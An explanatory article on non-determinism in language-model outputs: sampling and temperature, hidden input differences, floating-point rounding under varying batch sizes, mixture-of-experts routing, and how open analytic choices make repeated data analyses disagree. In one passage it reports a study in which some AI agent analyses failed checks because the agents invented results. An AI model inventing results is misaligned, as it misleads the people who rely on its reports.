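# Non-determinism in language-model outputs: why repeated requests give different results, and how to make interactive work repeatable

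## What counts as the same result

A large language model is a program that replies to a request, called the prompt, by continuing the text. The reply may contain prose, computer code or both. A program is deterministic if the same input always gives the same output. Language models, as most people use them, are not deterministic, so the same prompt sent twice can return different wording, different code or a different number. Part of the variation is deliberate, because the software picks each piece of text partly by chance. The rest is a side effect of how servers do their arithmetic, and it can persist after the user turns off the random selection. Someone who asks one question and reads one answer may never notice the variation, but it matters to anyone who uses the reply in further work. In data analysis, for example, the reply is usually a program, and other people rely on the figures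 it produces.

### One analyst's session

An analyst gives a chat assistant a year of sales records and asks for a chart of monthly revenue. The model writes a short program, and the assistant runs it to produce a chart with twelve blue bars. The analyst then asks only for the vertical axis to show thousands. The new chart has the new axis, but it also has a line instead of bars and a different title. When the analyst asks for the first chart again, the bars return in a paler blue, and the December total is slightly different from the original.

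This exchange mixes separate needs. When the analyst asks for thousands, they are iterating, so one detail should change and everything else should stay the same. When they ask for the first chart, they are going back, and nothing should differ, because they want the exact chart they already saw. A third need, reproducing, arises weeks later, when a colleague starts from the same records and tries to arrive at the same figures. This usually allows some variation, since the colleague cares about the revenue and hardly at all about the shade of blue.

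In *Data Analysis in the Era of Generative AI*, Inala, Wang and colleagues (2024) described a ChatGPT session that charted renewable electricity in five high-emission countries. Users could return to an earlier point in the chat, but the system could lose work along the way, such as a data transformation, and have to recompute it, possibly with a different result. Chat products have changed since, but people still want to return to earlier work. In *I Need to Find That One Chart*, Gu, Palani and Setlur (2026) asked ten data workers to reopen an analytical chat at least a week old. The participants looked for particular details and used what they remembered seeing to navigate the chat.

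### How a model produces a reply

Models work on tokens, which are pieces of text such as a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. Each model has a fixed list of them, its vocabulary, typically tens or hundreds of thousands long. To produce the next token, the model takes in all the text so far, the prompt as well as the reply up to that point, and computes one score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits. They can be any number, positive or negative, so a formula called the softmax turns them into probabilities that add up to one:

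p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the logit of token i, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is the temperature, a setting that controls how often less likely tokens come up. Software called the decoder then picks one token and adds it to the text, and the model computes new logits for the longer text. Hydari and Iqbal (2026) stress in *The Token Not Taken* that a single different token therefore changes the input to every later step.

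When the analyst's model reaches the chart type in the chart-drawing code, it might have only three possible next tokens.

| Token | Logit | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| bar | 2.0 | 0.547 | 0.924 |
| line | 1.5 | 0.331 | 0.076 |
| area | 0.5 | 0.122 | 0.0005 |

At T = 1 the three exponentials are 7.39, 4.48 and 1.65, which add up to 13.52, so "bar" gets a probability of 7.39 / 13.52, or 0.547. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) treats this as the neutral setting, which leaves the model's own probabilities unchanged. Lowering T to 0.2 multiplies every logit by five. This widens the gap between "bar" and "line" from 0.5 to 2.5 and makes "bar" 12 times as likely as "line", up from about 1.6 times.

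To choose, the decoder in effect lays the probabilities end to end between 0 and 1 and draws a random number. At T = 1, "bar" covers 0 to 0.547 and "line" covers 0.547 to 0.878, so the analyst had about a one-in-three chance of getting a line chart. A draw of 0.70 gives a line chart at T = 1 but a bar chart at T = 0.2, because "bar" covers a wider range at the lower temperature.

As T approaches zero, the top token's probability approaches one. The formula is undefined at T = 0 because it would divide by zero, so software treats that setting as a special case and takes the token with the highest logit, which is called greedy decoding. If tokens tie exactly, the software usually avoids a random choice by taking the one that comes first in the vocabulary. Greedy decoding fixes the choice but doesn't improve its quality, because a high probability, as Aboulalaâ puts it, means typical rather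 than correct.

At temperatures above zero, a computer generates the random draws with a formula that starts from one number, the seed, and the same seed gives the same sequence of draws. Hydari and Iqbal use this to show that sampling alone does not make a reply unrepeatable. If two copies of a model start with the same text and seed and compute the same logits, they get the same probabilities, make the same draw and pick the same token. They then enter the next step with the same text, and so on to the end of the reply. Their code for trying this runs two copies of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on an ordinary processor.

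The argument depends on repeated requests computing the same logits, and on a hosted service they often do not. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* observes that such services return varying replies even at temperature zero, where the seed has no effect, and traces this to arithmetic that changes with the number of requests a server is handling at once.

### Four levels of sameness

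Two replies can agree in one respect and differ in another, so calling them "the same result" requires saying at what level they match. Four levels are enough for most practical purposes.

The strictest standard is identical logits, meaning that every score agrees to the last bit at every step. You can't check this by looking at a chart. If a second run gave "line" a logit of 1.5001 instead of 1.5, greedy decoding would still pick "bar", and the reply could be identical. Qi, Reviriego and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens in *BlockLock*. They sent the same request repeatedly with greedy decoding, each time in a batch (the group of requests that a server computes together) with different companions, and compared the runs in pairs. Under ordinary batching, the generated text agreed in 52.59% of pairs, but the top twenty logits agreed at every step in only 35.93%. So in about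 one pair in six, the text matched although the scores differed. In one reply, a logit at step 280 was 24.5 where another run had 24.625, which swapped the order of two competing tokens, and the texts differed from there.

The next level down is identical text, meaning the same characters in the same order. It is the easiest to test, but also the easiest to fail over differences that do not matter. Two replies to the analyst might open with "Here is your chart" and "Here's the chart", or their programs might use different names for the same table, and still produce identical bars. For this reason, Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, scored agreement of the raw text and agreement of the answer extracted from it separately. *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026) reports that 1% to 7% of outputs differed as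 strings, while a second language model, acting as judge, found more than 99% equivalent, a figure that depends on the judge's accuracy.

Arithmetic problems allow a firmer check because each has a known solution. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) ran three models on school mathematics questions with greedy decoding, once with a prompt cache and once without. A prompt cache stores intermediate computation for the start of a prompt, but the model still generates the reply anew. The text differed on 34% to 47% of questions, though average accuracy changed by less than one percentage point. Between 1.1% and 2.0% of answers went from right to wrong, and a similar or slightly larger share went from wrong to right. These changes are harmless when comparing models, but they may matter to someone who needs the answer to one particular question.

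Identical behaviour is a looser standard than identical text. Two programs meet it if they produce the same output from the same data in the same software environment. For the analyst, that means the same twelve totals and the same picture. Identical text guarantees identical behaviour only when the data and the software environment are also fixed. Koop (2023), in *When Provenance Aids and Complicates Reproducibility Judgments*, shows one piece of plotting code producing two visibly different charts because one user had set different defaults for font, colours and axis limits. Koop also shows different code producing exactly the same chart, and a chart that looks the same at a glance although one data point is missing.

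It is hard to decide whether two charts are the same. Koop considers a pixel-by-pixel match overkill, but a change of colour scheme can alter what a viewer perceives. It is safer to compare the plotted numbers first, then specify which visual features must match. Some evaluations do neither. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (Cui and Alexander, 2026) checked only that each chart's image file existed, and it warns readers not to interpret the high pass rates as visual similarity.

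The loosest level is the same conclusion. If one program draws bars and another draws a line, or puts the axis in thousands, their behaviour isn't identical, but a manager looking at either chart still learns that revenue dipped in summer and peaked in December. If the second program leaves out refunds and its chart shows December below November, the conclusion differs too. Cui and Alexander saw both outcomes when they gave six models the same analysis of public appointment records from New Brunswick, ten times in each of 48 configurations. The slopes that the generated programs estimated varied in size and even in sign. Most runs still supported a human analyst's finding of no statistically significant relationship, but a few could have led a reader to report one.

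Runs that reach the same conclusion can still differ in ways that matter. Khatchadourian (2026), in *Replayable Financial Agents*, tested agents, which are language models that work in a loop, calling tools and acting on what the tools return. In one set-up, an agent ran three times on each of 50 invented data problems. It reached the same decision every time on 84% of the problems but called the same tools in the same order on only 26%. For a record with a negative price, all three runs ended in "quarantine", but only one had called the tool that alerts a human. The 84% may slightly overstate the agent's consistency, because the test software filled in "quarantine" whenever it could not read a decision.

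The level of sameness to ask for depends on the need. Going back to an earlier result requires identical text, at least of the code, run in the same environment. Iterating requires identical behaviour in everything except the requested change. Reproducing a result often requires only the same conclusion, although an auditor may insist on the same totals. Verma makes a similar point about evaluation, that "reproducible" is incomplete until someone names the level and the test for it, preferably before the run.

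### Rerun and replay

You can get a result a second time by rerunning the request, which sends it to the model again for a new reply, or by replaying it, which returns the recorded reply without running the model. According to *Causal Agent Replay* (2026), the reasoning behind replay is that nobody can reliably regenerate the model's reply, so a system should record it as an input and re-execute the ordinary deterministic code around it.

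*Does the way we write a theory change the program* (2026), a study of how language models turn written theories into programs, describes 320 calls to two model snapshots (dated, fixed versions of a model) at temperature 1.0. Repeating those calls is not guaranteed to produce the same programs. But when the researchers ran each saved program forwards and in reverse in both stages of the study, all 640 pairs of outputs matched byte for byte. A reader who starts from the saved replies, in the same software environment, gets the published numbers, while one who starts from the prompts is running what *NovaFabric* (2026), the documentation of a recorder for AI agents, calls a new experiment.

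One session can mix replays and reruns. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) describes a system that stores each reply under a fingerprint computed from the request. During a replay, a request with a matching fingerprint gets the stored reply. If somebody has edited the prompt, the fingerprint no longer matches and the system calls the model again. For the analyst, every step with an unchanged request would be a replay, and the edited step would be a rerun.

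The literature does not consistently distinguish "replay" from "rerun", so when a system is said to support "replay", it is useful to ask whether the model computes anything new. Khatchadourian uses "replay" for repeated execution, which is a rerun. Verma's "bitwise replay" is also a rerun, but it must produce identical tokens. The "mock" mode in *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) feeds recorded tool results to a new model, so the tool results are replayed while the model reruns. The "exact" mode in *NovaFabric* executes nothing and reports whether a recorded run had a fixed environment and a seed on every call.

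The meaning of a match depends on whether it came from a replay or a rerun. A replay returns identical text as long as the record is intact, whether or not the December total in it is right. A rerun can fail to match at any of the four levels, but only a rerun gives evidence about how far the result depended on chance. If the analyst's assistant had kept the first program, it could have put the first chart back on the screen at once. Only reruns can show whether a colleague who types the same request would get that chart.

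## Why an identical request can return different text

If the colleague types the analyst's request and gets a different chart, the cause may be random sampling, an input that only looks the same, a changed model, or rounding in the server's arithmetic. Rounding is best checked last, because any of the other causes can hide it and users of a hosted service can do little about it.

### Random sampling

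Sampling alone can make exact repeats rare, even when one option is much more likely than the rest at each choice. For example, writing a program might involve twenty independent choices, each between an option with probability 0.9 and one with probability 0.1. Two runs agree on any one choice with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. They agree on all twenty with probability 0.82²⁰, which is about 0.02, or one time in fifty.

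Someone who calls the model from their own code can test whether sampling causes the variation by setting the temperature to zero and sending the request several times. If the replies now match, sampling was the cause. If they still differ, it helps to keep the temperature at zero while looking for other causes, so that sampling doesn't affect the comparisons. Most chat products don't let users change the temperature, so their users should expect some variation from sampling.

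### An input that only looks identical

A user's message is only part of what the model reads. The chat software combines it with a system prompt (standing instructions from whoever runs the product), the earlier messages, any attached files, tool results and often today's date. A chat template then joins these pieces into one text, with markers to show who wrote what. A change in any piece gives the model a different input, which can shift the logits far more than rounding does.

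This explains much of the analyst's trouble. By the time they asked for the first chart again, the conversation contained two charts, one of them a line chart, so the model was answering a new request with a longer history. That is enough to explain the paler blue. The December total could have changed because somebody entered a late refund between the two queries, so the tool returned different data. Similarly, "the last twelve months" covers a different period once the month in the system prompt changes.

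Saving the complete text sent to the model in each run makes it possible to check, character by character, whether the inputs were identical. A trailing space is easy to miss by eye but can change the tokens. For exact reruns, Verma recommends recording the raw prompt, the exact chat template and the version of the tokenizer, which is the program that cuts text into tokens. Developers can save most of this because their own code assembles the request, although the provider may add text they can't see. Users of a chat product usually can't see the system prompt. Starting a new chat removes the history but leaves the date, the system prompt and any saved preferences in place.

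### A different model behind the same name

A provider can point an alias at a newer version of a model, so the same name may refer to a different model next month. Even when the model is fixed, its output depends on the software around it. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) notes that identical open-weight models, which anyone can download and serve, have performed differently across providers. Likely reasons include differences in chat templates, serving software and quantization, which stores the model's numbers with fewer digits to save memory.

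The same model can give very different results on different inference engines, the programs that load a model and compute its replies. Verma cites a 2026 survey by Pape and colleagues that compared five engines using the same prompts, number format and hardware. For one reasoning model, a type that writes out long working before it answers, accuracy on school mathematics questions differed by 16.6 percentage points between the most and least accurate engines. Some of the gap came from numerical differences and some from engine defaults that a user could correct. When Verma raised the maximum reply length from 256 to 512 tokens, the accuracy of Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba, rose from 52% to 92%, because many replies had been cut off before they reached an answer.

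Timing can help identify a new model or engine as the cause. Replies then tend to follow one pattern before the change and another after it, whereas sampling and rounding produce different replies within the same hour. Saving a few prompts with their replies makes it possible to compare replies from different dates.

### Rounding and the order of addition

Replies can still differ when the temperature is zero and both the input and the model are the same. The reason starts with how computers store numbers. Floating-point form keeps a fixed number of significant digits plus a scale, so it can hold very large and very small values but has to round most results. Thinking Machines, an AI company founded in 2025, shows the consequence in two lines:

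(0.1 + 1e20) − 1e20 = 0

0.1 + (1e20 − 1e20) = 0.1

The number 1e20 is a 1 followed by twenty zeros. In the first line, adding 0.1 to it exactly would take 22 digits, but the format holds about 16, so the computer rounds away the 0.1. In the second line, the two large numbers cancel first, so the 0.1 remains. Each addition follows the rounding rules correctly, but what gets rounded away depends on the running total. Thinking Machines also added the same eight numbers, whose true total is zero, in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals, all extremely close to zero.

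Language models often run in low-precision formats. One of the most common, bfloat16, uses 16 bits per number and keeps only two or three decimal digits, so the next value it can store after 1 is about 1.0078. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, give the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, which is just enough to round the total up to 1.0078. If 0.0016 is added to 1 first, the sum rounds back to 1, and it does so again when 0.0027 is added. In 32-bit format, both orders give the same result.

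### Why the order changes between runs

This explains why order matters, but not why two runs of the same calculation would use different orders. Most large models run on GPUs, chips that work on many threads at once. A common explanation, which Thinking Machines rejects, is that a GPU adds up the threads' results in whichever order they finish. Users of OpenAI's developer forum offered this theory in a discussion called *Why the API output is inconsistent*. Yuan and colleagues also attribute the order to thread scheduling in their preprint, *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, which Thinking Machines quotes as an example of this explanation.

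Some GPU operations do behave this way because they use atomic adds, in which each core adds its part to a shared total as soon as it is ready. But the forward pass, the computation that turns the text so far into logits, normally contains no atomic adds. It usually has enough separate sums for each core to compute whole ones. When the software has to split a sum, it can combine the partial totals in a fixed order. To test this, Thinking Machines multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU and got the same bits every time. *LLM-42* (2026), which proposes a method of deterministic decoding, also states that the kernels in the forward pass, the small programs that run on the GPU, give the same result whenever they get exactly the same input.

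The order of the additions depends on the size of the batch. When a server is busy, a batch contains many requests and each core can compute complete sums. When it is quiet, some cores would otherwise be idle, so the software may divide each sum among several cores and combine the parts. Both methods are mathematically correct, but they round differently. Thinking Machines multiplied one row of numbers by a matrix, first alone and then as one of 2,048 rows, and the results for that row differed by as much as 1,669. The test deliberately exaggerates the effect by using large positive and negative terms that nearly cancel. Each calculation gives the same result every time it is repeated on the same machine and software.

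A server as a whole is deterministic, because the same set of requests produces the same set of replies. But each user sends only one of those requests and cannot control how many others arrive at the same moment. Thinking Machines considers this variation in load the main cause of differing outputs at temperature zero, and it affects models on CPUs as well as GPUs. Anthropic's documentation, as quoted in *GYROval* (2026), also warns that identical inputs may produce different outputs at temperature zero. *GYROval* attributes this to batching rather than floating-point arithmetic, but the effect needs both, because batching changes the order of operations and rounding makes the result depend on that order.

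A prompt cache can also change the order of addition, even for a single request. In the attention step, the model combines information from all the text so far by computing long sums over the earlier tokens. Thinking Machines gives the example of software that works in blocks of 32 tokens. Without a cache, it can process 128 new tokens in four blocks. If 80 of them are already cached, some software handles those in three blocks and the other 48 in two, and five partial sums round differently from four. This may be why the prompt cache changed so many replies in Verma's tests, although Verma did not trace where the calculations first diverged.

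### One prompt, a thousand times

Thinking Machines sent Qwen3-235B, a much larger model from the same family, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The replies, each 1,000 tokens long, included 80 distinct texts. The most common appeared only 78 times, so two replies picked at random would match in full less than 8% of the time.

All the replies were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to Feynman's date of birth. At the next token, 992 runs continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City", both of which are correct. Those eight runs produced at most eight of the 80 distinct texts, so at least 72 came from later splits among the other 992.

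Thinking Machines then replaced the standard kernels with batch-invariant ones, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 replies were identical, which is strong evidence that changes in batch size had caused the variation. The figure of 80 texts, however, comes from one prompt on one model.

A developer who tries one prompt a few times could easily conclude that a service is more repeatable than it is. Verma first sent one fixed prompt to Qwen3-8B alone and in four kinds of batch. Only the reply from the batch of eight differed, starting at token 58. When Verma repeated the test five times, every reply was the same.

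### How a tiny difference changes the whole reply

Rounding usually changes a logit too little to affect which token is chosen, except when the top scores are nearly tied. For example, when the analyst's model chooses the chart type, "bar" and "line" might this time have almost equal scores. The numbers here are invented, and run B falls in a smaller batch.

| Token | Logit in run A | Logit in run B |
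|---|---|---|
| bar | 2.001 | 2.001 |
| line | 1.999 | 2.002 |
| area | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Choice at temperature zero | bar | line |

The logit for "line" has risen by 0.003, which is enough to overtake "bar". At the next step, the model continues a program that contains "bar" in run A and "line" in run B. Because the inputs now differ, the logits can differ by whole points rather than thousandths, even with no further rounding difference. Run A may go on to set the width of the bars, while run B may add a marker for each month and put the word "trend" in the title.

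The same shift would not have changed the choice in the earlier example, where the logits were 2.0 for "bar" and 1.5 for "line". If rounding moves each logit by at most ε, the gap between any two logits can shrink by at most 2ε. The choice can therefore change only if the two highest logits are within 2ε (0.006 in this case) of each other.

Yuan and colleagues report the probabilities of the leading candidates for the next token at the point where two runs diverged. In one run, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In the other, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. These probabilities imply that the gap between the two logits was about 0.125 in the first run and almost zero in the second. Neighbouring bfloat16 numbers between 16 and 32 are exactly 0.125 apart, and the logit that changed the reply in Qi and colleagues' test also moved by 0.125. This suggests that a single rounding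 step was enough to change the output in both cases.

*MarginGate* (Chu, Zhou and Zhang, 2026) measured how often such changes happen. It compared five open models, run in batches of different sizes, with a reference run whose arithmetic did not depend on the batch. It counted steps only until a reply first departed from the reference, since the two texts are not comparable after that. The chosen token changed at 0.3% to 1.3% of these steps. In four of the models, the replacement was always one of the top three candidates, and one of the top two at least 94% of the time. The fifth, a reasoning model, sometimes switched to a token much further down the list.

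These rates add up over a long reply. For Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, the rate on a set of mathematics problems was 0.48%. If every step carried that risk independently, the chance of a change somewhere in the reply would be 62% for 200 tokens and 99% for 1,000 tokens. The actual risk varies from step to step because it depends on where the near-ties fall. In the Feynman test, no run changed in the first 102 tokens.

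Chu and colleagues also tested whether the error grows as the reply gets longer. The stored computation for each earlier token differed from the reference by a small, steady amount until the first changed token, where the difference jumped, by more than forty times in Llama-3.1-8B. Yuan and colleagues describe small errors that build up during generation, but these measurements suggest a simpler explanation, that long replies vary more because they contain more near-ties.

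### Effects above temperature zero

Near-ties matter less when the model samples with a fixed seed, but they can still change the output. At temperature 1, the logits in the table give "bar" the interval from 0 to 0.4503 in run A and from 0 to 0.4497 in run B, so a draw of 0.45 would produce "bar" in run A and "line" in run B. Only about six draws in ten thousand fall between those two boundaries, whereas greedy decoding would switch tokens every time. However, any token with a moderate probability has such a boundary, so a sampled token can also change where there is no near-tie.

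Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, measured how much token probabilities vary when four models run on single GPUs with batches of two to sixteen prompts. The variation was clearest for probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 and much smaller near 0 or 1, as expected from the softmax formula. A small change δ in one token's logit changes that token's probability p by about p(1 − p)δ, which is 0.25δ at p = 0.5 and only 0.01δ at p = 0.99. The results were similar for all four models and on both Huawei and Nvidia chips.

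A hosted service with a fixed seed shows the same pattern. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* reports occasional differences in thousands of replies collected from OpenAI's service using fixed seeds, concentrated at a small number of token positions.

### Different hardware and number formats

Factors other than batch size can also change the order of addition or the rounding. Yuan and colleagues tested four models, two of them reasoning models, with greedy decoding in twelve set-ups, combining two types of Nvidia GPU, either two or four GPUs, and batches of 8, 16 or 32. The table gives the standard deviations of accuracy, in percentage points, and reply length, in tokens, across the twelve set-ups in bfloat16. AIME 2024 is a set of 30 competition problems, and MATH500 has 500 problems.

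| Model | Accuracy, AIME 2024 | Accuracy, MATH500 | Length, AIME 2024 | Length, MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 9.15 | 1.04 | 9,190 | 2,774 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 4.60 | 1.59 | 9,349 | 4,015 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0.83 | 211 | 53 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 0.94 | 119 | 124 |

The standard deviation of 9.15 points amounts to fewer than three answers, because the set has only 30 problems and each is worth 3.3 points. On the larger set, the same model's accuracy varied by about one point, hardly more than that of the ordinary models. The variation in length is much harder to dismiss. Part of the contrast is due to the token limits, which were 32,768 for reasoning models and 2,048 for the others. But reasoning models also have more opportunities to take a different path, and Yuan and colleagues found that these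 models' top two candidate tokens were often very close in probability.

The number format made a large difference. With DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on MATH500, more than 90% of the problems produced different text in at least one of the twelve set-ups in bfloat16, but only 2.2% did in 32-bit format. The extra digits make rounding errors so small that they seldom reverse the order of two candidate tokens. When Yuan and colleagues compared the hardware settings separately, the probability of the leading token varied more with four GPUs than with two, and slightly more on the older A100 chip than on the L40S.

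Yuan and colleagues changed the hardware or batch size between runs, so their results do not depend on the explanation about thread order. The results also mean that, even at a constant batch size, an identical request can return different text if a service moves it from one type of machine to another.

Verma found that the choice of software can matter just as much. Two libraries, FlashAttention and FlashInfer, carry out the same attention calculation in different ways. Switching between them changed the replies to 52% to 55% of 256 mathematics questions with Qwen3-8B, 39% with a Llama model and 43% with a Mistral model. Rerunning the Qwen model with the same library changed only 0.86% of replies, so most of the difference came from the switch. An engine update that replaces one library with another could therefore change the replies to the same prompts, even though the model is the same.

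### Mixture-of-experts models

Many large models use a mixture-of-experts design. Some of their layers contain many smaller networks, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. Users and researchers have suspected that this design causes variation in two ways.

One possible cause is competition between requests. Puigcerver, Riquelme and colleagues (2023), in *From Sparse to Soft Mixtures of Experts*, pointed out that if each expert accepts only a limited number of tokens, tokens from different requests compete for the available places. A request could then get a different expert because of what other people had asked, even with perfect arithmetic. Users in the OpenAI forum thread applied this idea to GPT-4. It would cause variation only on servers that impose such limits. *Capacity-Aware Inference* (2025) proposes the limits as a way to speed up replies and compares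 four models with and without them, so the models can run without them. Outsiders cannot tell whether closed services use them.

The other possibility is that the router magnifies rounding differences. It scores each expert and selects the highest few, so a tiny change can replace one expert with another when two are nearly tied for the last place. The layer's output then changes by much more than a rounding error. *Miles v0.1* (2026), which describes software for training models, notes that this can happen separately at every layer and for every token.

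Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, compared how two engines route tokens to experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B. They generated answers to 2,048 mathematics problems with an inference engine, then ran the same text through a training engine. About 10% of the router's choices differed, and 94% of tokens used a different expert in at least one layer. Reruns on the same server would probably change fewer choices, because two batches there differ less than two separate engines do. When Ma and colleagues made the training engine reuse the inference engine's recorded choices, the distance between the two engines' probabilities fell by half. That brought it almost to the level of a smaller model without experts, so routing had caused most of the extra disagreement.

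There is less evidence from reruns. When Verma repeated the batch test, two models without experts produced one and two distinct texts, respectively. Of the two mixture-of-experts models, Qwen3-30B-A3B produced two and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b averaged 3.8. The models differ in size and origin, and Verma did not record which experts were used, so the comparison cannot show how much of the variation came from routing.

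Mixture-of-experts routing amplifies rounding differences, but it does not create variation of its own unless a server limits how many tokens each expert can process. If the router receives exactly the same numbers, it chooses the same experts. The Feynman test supports this, because Qwen3-235B is a mixture-of-experts model and it produced 1,000 identical replies once the kernels were batch-invariant.

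## How different text becomes a different program, figure or chart

Most differences between two replies are harmless. In the earlier example, two runs agree on all twenty independent choices only one time in fifty, but this would not matter if every choice were about variable names or comments. Differences matter when they involve an unspecified choice, which is a decision that changes the result and that the request leaves open. Sampling or rounding determines which option the model takes in a particular run, and the options determine how far apart the results can be.

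### Four totals for March

The analyst's request for monthly revenue leaves at least two of these choices open. Suppose the March orders in the database total 1,000, and customers later returned goods worth 80. The database records times in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC). One of the orders, for 50, came in on the evening of 31 March UTC, when it was already 1 April at the company's office in Sydney. A program that adds up March revenue must subtract the refunds or ignore them, and must count the late order in March or April.

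| | Month by UTC | Month by local time |
|---|---|---|
| Refunds ignored | 1,000 | 950 |
| Refunds subtracted | 920 | 870 |

An accountant could defend any of the four totals, and none of the programs has a bug. A third yes-or-no choice, such as whether to include sales tax, could raise the number of totals to eight.

If the model subtracts refunds in 70% of runs and independently uses local time in 20%, the most common total is 920, at 56%. The other totals are 1,000 at 24%, 870 at 14% and 950 at 6%. Two runs give the same figure with probability 0.56² + 0.24² + 0.14² + 0.06², or about 0.39. Adding "net of refunds" to the request raises this probability to 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Naming the time zone as well raises it to 1, provided that the model follows both instructions and makes no mistakes. Temperature zero would also make the figure more stable, because the model would nearly always choose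 the more likely options and return 920. But nobody at the company would have chosen the definition behind that total, and 920 would be wrong for a finance team that reports 870.

Requests for charts leave much more open than this. *DV-World* (2026), a test of agents that draw charts, lists common gaps in users' requests. Users ask for the top products without saying how many, or for recent sales without giving a date. They leave out histogram bin widths, whether an average is a mean or a median, or the formula for a derived figure. Other gaps affect only how the chart looks. *RSIV-Harness* (2026) gives the examples of a request to visualise growth, which suits a line chart or a bar chart equally well, and a request to highlight categories, which could be done with colour or point size.

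It is useful to separate these gaps from ordinary mistakes. *Identifying & Interactively Refining Ambiguous User Goals for Data Visualization Code Generation* (2025) defines ambiguity as a difference between two errors:

E(I, C(U)) − E(I, C(U*))

Here, I is what the user intends, U is the request, U* is the best request the user could reasonably have made, C is whoever writes the code, and E measures how far the result falls from the intention. If the analyst wanted 870 and got 920 because the request left out local time, a better request would have removed the error, so the error counts as ambiguity. If the program read the wrong column despite a clear request, better wording might not have helped.

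### How much one choice can explain

The strongest evidence that open choices drive large differences comes from *When AI Analysts Disagree* (Gao and Xiao, 2026), which gave 150 coding agents the same ten years of trading records for one large American investment fund. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran 100 of the agents and Claude Opus 4.6 ran the other 50. Each agent worked alone and estimated the yearly trend in six quantities, including trading volume.

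The agents that measured volume in dollars found that it grew by about 6.1% a year, while those that counted shares found that it fell by about 4.6% a year. Both results are correct, because the fund's price rose over the period and fewer shares changed hands for more money. Since 60 of the 150 agents counted shares, two agents picked at random would disagree about the direction of the trend nearly half the time.

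The spread in the table is the interquartile range, the width of the middle half of the estimates, in per cent a year. The third column gives the range of spreads among agents that took the same option.

| Quantity | Spread, all agents | Spread, same option | Most important choice | Variance it explains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volume | 10.69 | 0.11 to 0.25 | Dollars or shares | 95% |
| Quoted spread (gap between best buying and selling prices) | 0.43 | 0.003 to 0.11 | Logarithm or plain value | 88% |
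| Price impact | 10.34 | 1.35 to 2.59 | Type of measure | 62% |
| Volatility | 0.54 | 0.005 to 0.12 | Logarithm or plain value | 21% |
| Market efficiency | 2.43 | 1.45 to 2.73 | Absolute or signed values | 17% |
| Realised spread (what dealers keep of the gap) | 5.28 | 1.26 to 3.26 | How to weight trades | 14% |

The price-impact row leaves out six agents that used the same measure and got much more scattered estimates. For volume, one line in the instructions would have removed almost all the disagreement. The same is true of volatility, although the choice explains only 21% of the variance there, probably because a few extreme estimates inflate the variance without affecting the middle half of the estimates. For market efficiency, agents that agreed on the most important choice still differed almost as much as the whole group, so getting one answer would require settling several choices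 together.

Some of this variation is between the two models and would not appear if only one of them were rerun. For example, every Opus agent measured market efficiency with one family of statistics, while 87% of the Sonnet agents used another. Gao and Xiao also gave the task to 35 agents running OpenAI models, and 34 of them counted shares. Switching models can therefore change the default definition of a figure even when the request stays the same.

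Some variation comes from errors. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) reports nearly 5,000 analyses of three datasets by four models. One of the four, Claude Sonnet 4.5, checked each analysis. Even with a neutral prompt, 23% failed the check, for instance because the agent invented results or estimated the wrong quantity. The analyses that passed still disagreed, although every agent working on a given dataset had the same hypothesis and the same quantity to estimate. On a question about television news and political views, the estimates that passed ranged from negative to positive, depending on choices such as which control variables to include and how to combine survey years. The analyses used several models and some deliberately slanted prompts, so the range is wider than one user would see by repeating one request.

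Reviewing the finished report may not reveal the problem. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) describes agents that reached opposing conclusions from one immigration dataset, much as human research teams had. In that study, 86% of the agents' reports passed a methods review by AI, and 78% satisfied most of the human experts who read them.

### 480 attempts at one analysis

The study by Cui and Alexander of appointment records in New Brunswick, a Canadian province, comes closer to the analyst's situation, because it repeated identical requests and looked at where the programs parted. The work resembles what a manager might give a junior analyst, and the instructions are about as detailed:

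1. Combine twelve yearly files, from 2013 to 2024, into one table. They hold 3,718 appointments.
2. Sort the records and mark an appointment as a reappointment if the same name, position and organisation have appeared before.
3. For each organisation and year, count the appointments and reappointments and calculate the reappointment rate.
4. Fit a straight line that relates the reappointment rate to the number of appointments.
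5. Draw a scatter plot with that line on it.

Cui and Alexander gave this task to Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.2, Gemini Flash 3 and Gemini Pro 3. In one version, a single prompt contained all five steps and the model wrote one program. In the other, five prompts produced five programs that ran in sequence. With four temperatures (0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1) and ten runs of each combination, this made 480 attempts. GPT-5-mini accepts only its default temperature of 1, so all 80 of its attempts used that setting.

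Some attempts never produced a result. Splitting the task into five prompts made this more common, because one failed program stopped all the later ones. Gemini Flash 3 finished every attempt with the single prompt but none with the five prompts, where it failed the same way each time by mishandling a file path at the second step.

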